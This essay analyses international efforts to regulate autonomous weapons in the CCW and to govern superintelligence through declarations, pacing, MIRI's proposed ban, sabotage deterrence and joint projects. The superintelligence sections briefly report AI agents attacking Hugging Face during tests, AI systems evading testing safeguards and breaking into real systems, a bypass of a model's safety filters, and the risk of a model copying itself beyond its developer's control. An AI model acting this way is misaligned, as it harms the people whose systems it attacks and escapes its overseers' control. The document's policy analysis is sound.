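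There is a serious case for requiring consensus. Japan, South Korea and India all value the CCW because the main military powers take part, and rules those powers helped to write are more likely to change how they fight. In return for taking part, the powers get a veto. They might not strictly need it, because a CCW protocol binds only the states that choose to join it, so Russia and the US could let others adopt one and stay out. They presumably object because a treaty would still affect them by making the weapons disreputable and putting pressure on allies and suppliers. India, which has also been wary of new rules, warned openly against "stigmatization" of the technology.

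### What the experts agreed in September

The experts adopted a non-binding report on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a planning meeting the following week, includes the chair's summary. The report describes what a lethal autonomous weapon system is and affirms that humanitarian law applies to it. It calls for control and human judgment so that attacks comply with the law, measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and human accountability.

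Agreeing on a description was an advance, since the lack of one had held up the talks for years. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) contained an earlier version, which covered a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained on the last day of the September session that the final wording refers to what a system "is capable of", whatever its designers intended. Under this interpretation, the machine selects the targets if the people planning an attack name only a category and the machine determines which objects within it to hit, but not if the planners have themselves picked out a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation.

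This helps with the earlier case, in which a brigade launches drones at a tank formation that then scatters. Sending the drones after that formation would count as human selection, but letting them hunt for any tank nearby would not. The two parts of the description still conflict slightly, because a drone that someone has aimed at one formation may also be able to hunt on its own.

The word "lethal" also stayed in, though many states wanted to drop it. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, these states pointed out that humanitarian law doesn't classify weapons by whether they kill, and that an autonomous weapon can also destroy buildings. China, India, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the US were among those that wanted to keep the word.

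States sought consensus by deleting disputed text. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from the day before that week's session ended, the chair explains why he cut a whole paragraph. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. Austria regretted the cut because the paragraph covered manufacturing, which made it one of the few parts that would have applied before anyone used a weapon.

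The draft lost more provisions in the final hours. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. France later listed the missing provisions, including legal reviews for modified weapons and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters. Panama added ethical considerations to the list. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Washington Post reporting, attributes the removal of several safeguards to the American and Russian delegations.

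### What would human control require?

Almost every government, including Russia's, says that people must stay in control of autonomous weapons. They can agree on this because "control" can mean anything from approving every target to choosing only the area, time and type of target before launch.

The experts' report does not settle how much human judgment and control is required. Italy's delegate said that people could exercise them "directly or indirectly". Turkey accepted the text on the understanding that it required no constant, direct control and created no new legal standard. Russia wants each state to decide the "forms and methods", which would make it hard to say that any state had broken the rule.

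Even the order of words in the draft became contentious. In 2025 the draft called for "context-appropriate human judgment and control". By September 2026 delegates were referring to "control and human judgment", which doesn't strictly require the control to be human. Human Rights Watch (2026) had asked for "human" to apply to both words. It also wanted the draft to keep the safeguards that only a human could change a weapon's targets and mission and that someone could deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

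Those safeguards would restrict weapons more than any general phrase. A swarm that chose new targets after its original ones had gone would violate the first. A drone with no radio link, like Russia's V2U, could not meet the second after launch, unless perhaps it carried a timer that disabled it. Armies that want weapons to keep working through jamming have an obvious reason to resist rules this specific.

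### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC proposes banning two kinds of autonomous weapons and restricting the rest. The first kind is unpredictable weapons, whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, such as a system that keeps learning in the field and changes its targeting criteria. The second is weapons designed or used to target people directly.

The restrictions would apply to all other autonomous weapons. Armies could use them only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and incoming missiles. A bridge or a lorry can become a lawful target because of how an enemy is using it, but judging that takes knowledge of the situation that a target profile doesn't contain. The ICRC would also limit how long a weapon operates, over what area and on what scale, generally keep it away from civilians, and require a person to supervise it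 and be able to switch it off.

The truck-hunting swarm from the previous section could remain legal near the front, but only if people supervised it and could stop it. It would be illegal in a town, and no one would have to estimate the ratio of trucks to civilian cars first. The "slaughterbots" of the mass-killing scenario would be illegal everywhere. A limit on scale would also restrict the number of drones in each use, which reviews of individual weapons ignore, but it would not stop a government from stockpiling millions.

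The experts' text borrows the two-part structure, and France and Switzerland both praised it for that, but it leaves out the most demanding content. In August the ICRC (2026) urged states to keep the description of the weapons intact. It also recommended adding the ban on targeting people and the rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, neither of which was in the draft. Turkey, a reluctant state, took the text's use of "must" to restate duties that each country already had.

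### Who wants what

Peru helped write the 2023 draft protocol, and its ambassador chaired the November conference's committee on new weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push at the conference. They proposed finishing a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting.

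France and Germany have long favoured banning some systems and regulating others. In September, France said the next mandate could be for negotiations, but that France would work with others towards something every party could accept. Germany joined France, Belgium and Singapore in a paper on how the talks might continue. The UK praised the experts' report and wanted a new mandate to build on it, but did not ask for a treaty.

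The US welcomed the report as well, and its delegate reasonably argued for patience because experts would need more days and specialist subgroups to settle questions such as when an updated weapon needs a new review. But the US proposed a five-year process that would end in a non-binding text of voluntary norms. At the present pace of drone development, armies would already have been using the weapons it described for years by the time it arrived in 2031.

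Russia sees no "convincing arguments" for new limits and says that autonomous weapons have advantages in complying with humanitarian law. It wanted the experts' group to remain "a forum for discussions". China took a softer public line, backing new rules within the CCW and a mandate that everyone could accept. In 2022 it proposed banning only "unacceptable" systems, which had to have all five listed features, including being impossible to stop once started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so it is unclear how much China would give up. *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (Mills, 2026) lists Israel with Russia and the US among the opponents of a binding treaty.

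### Five days in Geneva

The review conference nearly failed before it discussed weapons. On 12 and 13 November, two smaller CCW meetings ended without adopting their agendas because Russia wanted new limits on when observer organisations could speak. Russia was targeting the European Union, an observer since 1995, which had used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Under Russia's proposal, all observers would share one slot at the end of the day and have to speak "in a non-politicised manner", and a complaint from any party would end the whole slot. Ireland, speaking as holder of the EU Council presidency, called this "a prospective veto", and the US also objected.

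On the opening day, 16 November, Russia then blocked the conference's own agenda, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported. When delegates did get to the substance, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how it shrank over the following days:

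| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A protocol, and later "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
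| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate" an instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Løvold, who writes for a group that campaigns for a treaty, reports a rumor that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions to accept any negotiations. If the rumor is true, the majority made most of its concessions to someone who could not have agreed to what it wanted.

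The mandate they adopted gives the experts' group 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The group will also recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. It will meet in March 2027 and again from August to September that year.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while Beatrice Fihn of Lex International said that states were "pushing the can down the road", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The experts have moved forward a little on paper, from drafting elements of an instrument to drafting the instrument. But the parties used the same verb, "elaborate", in 2021, and a state that dislikes the outcome can now block the text, the recommendation on its legal form, and its adoption in 2028. Negotiators quoted in NPR's *Killer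 robots* (2026) considered the agreement better than nothing, which seems fair.

### The military case against a ban

Militaries have practical reasons for wanting autonomous weapons. A sailor has no time to approve each shot at a dozen incoming missiles, and jamming can cut a pilot off from a drone. Machines can also spare soldiers' lives, which matters a lot to a country with a small population facing a large enemy.

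The ICRC's plan deals with missile defence fairly well, since supervised guns that shoot down missiles would stay legal. Jamming is a harder problem. The plan would not affect a drone that only locks on to a tank its pilot has chosen, but it would ban one that has to find infantry for itself in a jammed area, and an army might lose ground without such drones. Supporters of the ban are asking armies to accept that risk, and it would be better if they said so.

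Russia's humanitarian argument also has some merit. A machine doesn't panic or take revenge, and good sensors may tell a tank from a bus more reliably than a frightened gunner can. This supports using autonomy against vehicles more than against people. A soldier who is surrendering or badly wounded is no longer a lawful target, and recognising surrender requires judging context and intention, which software does less reliably than it recognises the outline of a tank. Software errors can also spread further than one careless soldier's mistakes, because the same flaw can recur in every drone that runs the software, perhaps thousands of times before anyone notices.

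Russia and, to some extent, the US also maintain that existing law is enough. That law forbids the worst attacks, but it leaves each government to decide in private how much human control it requires. Austria warned in September that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law.

The objection that treaty supporters have most trouble answering is that states could cheat without being detected. A software change that no outsider can see can let a drone attack without the human approval it previously required. A government that expects its rival to cheat has little reason to give up a weapon that works.

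### Going around the veto

The UN General Assembly votes by majority, and it includes more than 60 states that have never joined the CCW. In December 2024 it passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. The resolution led to open consultations in New York but did not start negotiations. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved another resolution by 156 votes to 5. The US, which had voted in favour the year before, joined Russia in voting against.

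The General Assembly could go further, as it did with the Arms Trade Treaty. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked that treaty at a conference that required consensus. Five days later its supporters took the finished text to the Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. There is no finished treaty text on autonomous weapons, but if the experts produced one by 2028 and a few states blocked it, its supporters could also take it to the Assembly.

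Some states have looked for a way around the deadlock inside the CCW. Panama suggested exploring Article 8, under which a majority of at least 18 parties can call a conference to consider a new protocol. This route would avoid a fight over the agenda, but the conference would have to adopt the protocol in the same way as the convention, which was adopted by consensus in 1980.

Willing states could also write a treaty outside the CCW. Governments did this for landmines after the CCW's parties declined to ban them in 1996. Canada invited interested states to draft a treaty, and 122 of them signed it in Ottawa in December 1997, 14 months later. Norway led a similar process on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, after CCW talks stalled in 2006. States adopted that treaty in 2008. Both processes let governments vote if they had to and left out countries that would have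 diluted the text.

Grete Herlofson, who heads the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and others in November to prepare a "parallel process" on this model. Even some states that want a treaty oppose the idea. South Africa called for negotiations in September but warned against moving them outside the CCW, and South Korea and India also fear that a second forum would create separate sets of rules. The two-year mandate now in place gives cautious governments an excuse to wait until 2028.

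### What would a treaty without the main military powers achieve?

The landmine treaty changed a good deal even though the US, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined. More than 160 countries did join, and they destroyed over 50 million stored mines. The legal trade nearly stopped. Recorded deaths and injuries from mines and explosive remnants fell from over 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013, though clearance and the end of several wars also contributed, and later wars pushed the number up again. Even the US made little use of anti-personnel mines for decades.

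Support for the mine ban treaty weakened when some of its members felt threatened. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided in 2025 to leave it because they wanted mines to defend their borders against Russia. Lithuania also left the cluster munitions treaty. The US supplied Ukraine with cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. Most of the countries that gave up these weapons had not expected to need them, and some changed their minds once they thought they did.

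Autonomous weapons would probably strain a treaty more than landmines did. By the 1990s many officers thought landmines had limited value, and hospitals were treating many of their victims. Generals now regard autonomous drones as central to the next war, and these drones have so far had fairly few civilian victims. Inspectors can also recognize a mine by sight, but not a drone that is running forbidden software.

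Such a treaty could still make some catastrophes less likely. It could forbid members to build or sell drones that hunt people. This ban would most affect governments that have to buy such weapons abroad, including those that might use them against their own populations. Members could also refuse to export components or to host an ally's weapons. Banks and engineers might avoid work on these weapons, as many investors avoided cluster munitions. The US fights alongside allies, so it would have to plan around the rules of any ally that joined.

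A treaty that the major military powers did not join would do very little to prevent accidental war between nuclear powers, because it would not bind the navies most likely to meet in a disputed strait. A narrow agreement among three or four governments would help more. It could, for instance, keep their autonomous weapons away from each other's nuclear forces or require a person to approve any shot at a crewed ship. Those governments could make such an agreement without the consent of the other CCW parties.

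## What has been agreed and proposed for superintelligence?

No government has accepted a binding limit on how capable an AI system may become. World leaders signed two declarations on frontier AI in the autumn of 2026, and Britain hopes to agree a third in 2027, but these texts mostly concern testing, incident reports and shared information. The United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading models, have signed neither. Researchers, executives and campaigners have proposed going much further. Their proposals include slowing development, prohibiting superintelligence until it is safe, relying on the threat of sabotage, and replacing rival projects with a joint one.

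### The call from Finland and Norway

Finland and Norway launched the first declaration on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. The official list that day, in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), had 22 names: leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries, plus the president of the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives 21 countries and the Commission, and *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) gives 22 countries. These counts are probably higher because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, so counting names produces too many countries.

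The signatories want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by qualified outsiders with enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

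The institution is the most ambitious of these ideas because it would give governments a reason to meet before a disaster. But the leaders named no thresholds and only asked other governments to explore the idea. Meeting also wouldn't oblige states to act, and the parties to the CCW have been meeting about autonomous weapons since 2014.

Testing before release is a limited safeguard. AI systems can cause harm during the tests, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and release testing doesn't cover a company's best model if the company keeps it for its own research. The declaration acknowledges that AI systems have recently got around testing safeguards and broken into real-world systems, but none of its three demands specifically covers safety during tests, and it doesn't mention models that companies use only internally. It also doesn't mention superintelligence or recursive self-improvement.

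None of this is binding. On 22 September, Stanciuc listed the US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India among the countries that had not signed, but France had joined by 24 September. Britain's absence was odd because its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI.

### What companies promised in Paris

President Emmanuel Macron's Paris call, which leaders and executives agreed on 9 November, has support from fewer countries but also from companies. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gave the first official list, with six states, ten companies and four civil society groups. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine states and nine companies. Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK had joined, and Sakana AI, a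 Japanese developer, was no longer listed.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral AI signed the Paris Call. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that Google, Meta and China did not. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but the US didn't sign.

The companies made one promise that bears directly on loss of control, which was to build mechanisms that can shut down their models, "including during training and internal use". That would cover the secret in-house model that EU law may miss. But the promise extends only to operations within a developer's control, so it wouldn't help with a model that had copied itself to somebody else's server. The companies also didn't say when they would use the mechanisms, so a developer could keep the promise without ever shutting down a model.

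Other commitments have similar gaps. Developers will disclose known risks but will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate". They will comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, which adds little in a country that has none. Governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels and clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. All signatories agreed to share information about AI control incidents and other early signs of serious harm, and to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations.

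CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration is too weak. It contains no shared risk limits, meaning levels of danger at which every signatory would have to stop. The Dutch government calls it a "diplomatic statement", which seems a fair description of its legal force. The wording also varied slightly at first. Ottawa's version calls for immediate results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, and the version in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) adds verification.

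The early-warning commitment may be the most useful part. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had early signs of trouble but didn't recognise their significance. A company that had to describe such signs to outsiders might take them more seriously, and other companies could check their own agents for the same behaviour.

### Britain's plan for the G20

Burnham's "Manchester Compact" is still only an aim. He wants the G20, a group of the largest economies, to agree it while Britain holds the presidency in 2027. According to Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it would have four guardrails:

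- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first guardrail describes an outcome that nobody yet knows how to guarantee for a system much more capable than people. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models and advises Burnham, wrote to him that there was "no reliable evidence" that present safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. It also thought that AI self-improvement without human involvement had come a lot closer in recent months, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)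 reported.

The G20 has a large advantage over the groups behind the other two declarations because the US and China both belong to it. But it normally works by consensus, so either country could weaken the text, as Russia and the US did with the mandate on autonomous weapons. The leaders' summit is also not until November 2027, and Burnham acknowledged that the world couldn't wait that long to act. Some steps don't need a treaty or anyone's consent. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Britain has offered to help other countries with testing.

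### What the UN can do

The 40 experts on the UN's scientific panel on AI summarise research for governments but don't prescribe policy. The panel can't inspect a laboratory or order one to stop. According to Aguirre, who now heads the Future of Life Institute, the panel warned on 21 September 2026 that safeguards were "unravelling" after the Hugging Face attack.

The Security Council could in principle do both, because its resolutions can bind every UN member. On 23 September it heard from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. All three wanted international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. But the US and China can each veto the Council's resolutions, so it can't impose a rule on frontier AI that either opposes.

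The day before that briefing, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI in his farewell address to world leaders. President Donald Trump rejected any international scheme for governing AI at the same gathering.

### American and Chinese positions

Trump seems to object to other countries having a say in controls, rather than to controls themselves. In June 2026, his administration barred foreign governments, companies and individuals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, as MLex's *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI* reported. It did so because of a technique for getting past Fable 5's safety filters, which might have let users use the model in cyberattacks. According to German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, access to Mythos 5 returned on 30 June for a small group of approved users. Fable 5 came back a day later with stronger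 protections.

The US government can therefore restrict a frontier model at very short notice, and is occasionally willing to. Allies took this as a warning about their dependence. At the G7 summit that month, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued that sharing the best models was in everyone's "mutual interest", according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026).

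The Trump administration talks about building superintelligence mostly in terms of winning. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They also quote a congressional commission's 2024 recommendation for a programme to reach AGI first, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

China presents itself as a supporter of international AI governance. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and Chinese officials regularly say that the UN should lead on AI. But China signed neither of that autumn's declarations, and its proposals have focused more on sharing AI than on limiting it.

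Whether China is racing matters because "the Chinese won't pause" is the main American argument against slowing down. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Their judgment is about the government, and companies may have other plans. Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, named superintelligence as his company's ultimate goal in September 2025. The government could also change course quickly if it came to believe that the US was about to succeed.

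Trump and Xi met twice in the autumn of 2026. The channel for AI incidents and the understanding about human involvement in military decisions could help with accidents, but neither government announced a limit on developing more capable models.

### Slowing down together

In September, Amodei called for a slower pace, and the leaders of rival companies quickly endorsed the call. He has followed up with a plan for a "speed limit" on AI improving itself, according to a headline in The Straits Times.

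Pacing lets development continue but leaves more time between models. Suppose a company finishes a stronger model every two months and needs three months to test one properly. Testers won't understand a model until after it has helped build its successor, and a single team that tests every model in turn will fall another month behind each time. If the company waits four months between models, the team can finish each test with a month to spare. People who disagree about whether superintelligence should ever exist can still support the longer interval, which is probably why the idea spread so fast.

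The approach assumes that those who slow down can either stay ahead of everyone else or persuade them to slow down too. Staying ahead is a matter of arithmetic. If the followers keep moving at the leaders' old speed, then:

time until the followers catch up = lead ÷ share by which the leaders slow down

Estimates of the American lead over China vary. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, thought that the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into an American pause. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the best Chinese model with downloadable weights about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in December.

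| American lead | Leaders slow by a quarter | Leaders slow by half | Leaders stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 6 months | 24 months | 12 months | 6 months |

The serious version of the argument that the Chinese won't pause is that if American companies alone halved their speed, they would lose a three-month lead by the middle of 2027. They could not then use that lead for a second slowdown.

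Supporters of pacing reasonably reply that followers study the leaders' products, copy their published methods and sometimes train on their models' output, so slowing the leaders should slow the followers too, though nobody knows by how much. The leaders could also save most of the delay for the most dangerous stage, when AI begins to run AI research by itself. A few extra months would be worth more at that stage than they would a year earlier. And if China isn't yet racing, an American slowdown might be a good opportunity to start talks.

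Enforcement is the weaker part of the proposal. A chief executive can endorse a slower pace without giving anything up, and rivals who can't see each other's internal models will suspect one another of cheating. Companies that coordinate their schedules may also breach competition law. Trump responded to Amodei's call by saying that the US needed only a smart president to rein in AI, according to a New York Times headline that Rendall and colleagues cite. A month earlier, Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, had argued for speeding up American innovation and slowing the country's rivals.

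Some campaigners think pacing concedes too much because it leads to the same outcome a little later. Aguirre wants every country to halt the development of recursive self-improvement, license frontier systems before companies build them, and bar companies from its market if they can't meet basic safety requirements. Market access gives countries without a leading AI company some influence, but a laboratory that expects to gain enormously from superintelligence may not care much about losing customers in a small market such as Norway.

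### Prohibition until it is safe

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including many researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last at least until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The statement was a few lines long and didn't explain how the ban would work.

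Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, have drafted an agreement that tries to explain it. The US and China would lead a coalition open to all countries and form the first members of an executive council that governed it. The draft limits training by the total number of calculations, or FLOP:

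| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Fewer than 10²² | Free |

These limits are very low by current standards. The prohibition would start at a tenth of the computing power at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk, and at a hundredth of the level in California's SB 53. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, so nobody could legally train another model with that much computation. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and too high a limit could be fatal.

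To enforce the limits, the coalition would track down AI chips and require any group more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, to be kept in a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each did 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, they would take about a week to reach the monitored level and two years to reach the prohibited one. A violator would need many such groups working together, which would be easier to notice than a single group.

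Limits on computing power wouldn't be enough, because better methods keep reducing the amount needed for a given ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this amount falls by a factor of three each year. They would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, while allowing narrow applications such as self-driving cars. They think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research, and that governments could watch for it through interviews, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work.

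States that refused to join would lose access to chips and chip-making equipment. If a country went ahead anyway, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to other ways of disrupting the project. The restrictions might last for decades, and would end only when researchers had a long record of solving alignment problems and governments had dealt with misuse and other dangers.

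Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would mean forgoing useful AI, losing the American lead, hurting industry and financial markets, and risking leaks of secrets to inspectors. It would also give states more power over researchers and data centres, which an authoritarian government could abuse. They argue that the present course is worse for freedom because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence.

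The plan depends on American and Chinese leaders becoming frightened enough, at roughly the same time, to accept its terms. Scher and colleagues admit that these leaders weren't frightened enough in 2025, and the events of 2026 suggest that they still aren't. A ban could also backfire if most countries obeyed it and one secret project didn't, because the least cautious government might then build superintelligence with no competition.

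Part of the answer is that a secret project would need thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make. Governments also wouldn't have to adopt everything at once, because the draft includes a staged version that starts with transparency and confidence-building, much as nuclear arms control did. The Trump-Xi incident channel could count as a small first stage, although neither leader has described it that way.

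Automated AI research is a newer and harder problem. Scher and colleagues designed their rules around training, and they warned that if developers built an AI able to automate much of AI research, governments would have to control its use as well. AI now does a growing share of the research at leading companies. Inspectors learn little from interviewing a few thousand scientists if a model in a monitored data centre can do similar work and nobody reads its output. In 2025, Scher and colleagues considered their draft technically sufficient "if implemented today". A version for 2027 would probably have to restrict what people may ask existing models to do, which would make it much more intrusive.

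### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang took a gloomier view of governments in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They expect a state that saw its rival close to building superintelligence to sabotage the project rather than wait to be dominated. They call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

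A state could begin with spying and then secretly corrupt a rival's training runs through cyberattacks. If that failed, it could attack power stations or data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the superpowers can already more or less sabotage each other in this way, because data centres are large, fragile and hard to hide. They advise governments to make the steps of escalation clear to each other and to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people.

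The attraction is that deterrence needs no trust and no signatures. It does need each state to see what the other is doing and to be able to stop it. Suppose success would be worth *W* to the state that builds superintelligence, a wrecked project would cost it *C*, and its rivals have a probability *p* of stopping it. A state that cares only about these results will go ahead if:

(1 − *p*) × *W* > *p* × *C*

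So the threat deters it only if *p* is greater than *W* ÷ (*W* + *C*). If the prize is worth nine times the loss from a wrecked project, rivals need a better than 90% chance of stopping the project. If it is worth 99 times as much, they need more than 99%. Nuclear deterrence can work despite far more doubt, because an attacker risks the destruction of its own country, a much greater loss than some data centres.

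Rivals are unlikely to be that sure, because AI capability is so hard to measure. A state could attack too late to achieve anything, or so early that it risks war over a project years from success. Secrecy makes this worse, because a training run that fails from sabotage can look like one that failed from a bug. A government that doesn't recognise the sabotage learns nothing about what to expect from its next attempt. Rendall and colleagues worry that a country might enter a confrontation without realising that its systems were already compromised.

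Defenders of the strategy can reply that sabotage doesn't have to work the first time. Five independent attempts, each with a 40% chance of success, would have a 92% chance of stopping the project. Thousands of people work on frontier AI, and spies need to recruit only a few of them. Even an unreliable threat of sabotage might persuade leaders that a negotiated limit was the better option. That last reply seems the most convincing, but it makes sabotage a reason to reach an agreement rather than a replacement for one.

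Under MIRI's draft, members would also ultimately threaten to disrupt whoever breaks the rules, but they would already have agreed on what counts as a violation, and inspectors would have checked for one first. Under pure deterrence, each government decides for itself what it will not tolerate and may learn the other's limit only after crossing it. Settling that disagreement with a missile strike on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country would be very dangerous.

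### Building it together

States other than the US and China have more modest reasons to want a joint project. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote with researchers from seven institutions in Europe and Canada, proposes that "AI bridge powers" pool their computing power, data and researchers to build frontier models of their own. The problem they face is that the US controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*.

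Those shares leave about 5% for everybody else, so even if every country outside the US and China joined, the project would have roughly 10%. But several American companies split the 75%, so the project would be less far behind any one of them. Its prospects for talent look even better, because 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the US and China. Many of them presumably work for American companies already, which is why the plan refers to calling them home.

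The American ban on foreign access to Anthropic's models came seven months after the blueprint and supports the argument about dependence. A country whose banks and hospitals rely on a foreign model can lose it overnight. But a bridge-power project would do little to reduce the danger of superintelligence, and might increase it by adding another competitor to the race. Its backers can answer that governments with their own frontier model would have something to offer in negotiations, and would no longer have to depend on American and Chinese companies' claims about what such models can do.

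A single project that replaced the national ones would address the danger more directly. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI leaders Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever made a similar suggestion, that major governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join. As an alternative, they mentioned an agreed limit on how fast frontier AI improves each year. They also expected superintelligence to eventually need an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with the power to inspect systems and require audits.

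The agency is the milder option, since companies would keep building and the agency would check them. It is close to the institution that the leaders called for in September 2026, although they didn't ask for a right to inspect. A joint project would go further by removing the competition. With no rival about to overtake it, the project could spend a year on a safety problem.

For that to work, the US would have to hand its greatest technological advantage to a body it shared with China, yet the US currently won't sign even a non-binding declaration with Canada. The members would also have to trust the project's staff not to take what they learned home and start again in secret. Supporters can point out that each superpower might prefer a shared superintelligence to a serious chance that the other builds one alone. A government confident of building it first won't have that preference, so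 the offer may be most persuasive when neither side can tell who is ahead.

Scher and colleagues make the more basic objection that an international body wouldn't know how to align superintelligence any better than a company does. They would allow a globally monitored project as one of the conditions for ending the halt, after the alignment research has succeeded. If the project came first, its members would still have to decide who could order it to stop. Any government could shut down the work for its own reasons if each member had that power, while a country convinced of mortal danger could be outvoted if stopping required a majority.

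## Should the two risks be governed together?

Governments would probably do better to negotiate separately over autonomous weapons and superintelligence, and to work jointly only where the two overlap, as in nuclear command or arsenals controlled by software. The two problems need agreement from different people, and merging the talks would let a state that can block one set of rules block the other. The main argument for linking the talks more closely is that the weapons talks are practice for the harder negotiation over superintelligence. That argument has weakened since Anthony Aguirre made it in 2020.

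### What each pairing is for

Guterres joined the two risks in a single sentence of his farewell address in September 2026. *UN chief warns of humans handing power to machines* (Louis, 2026) reports that he said people were giving up power to machines and gave two examples, AI agents "going rogue" and autonomous weapons that had moved "from science fiction to military reality". But he proposed different remedies. For AI in general, *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (Slodkowski, 2026) reports that he asked the leading countries to share what they learn about safety risks and to cooperate on testing. He wanted to ban the weapons, which he said "must have no place in our future" (Moyo, 2026, *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate*).

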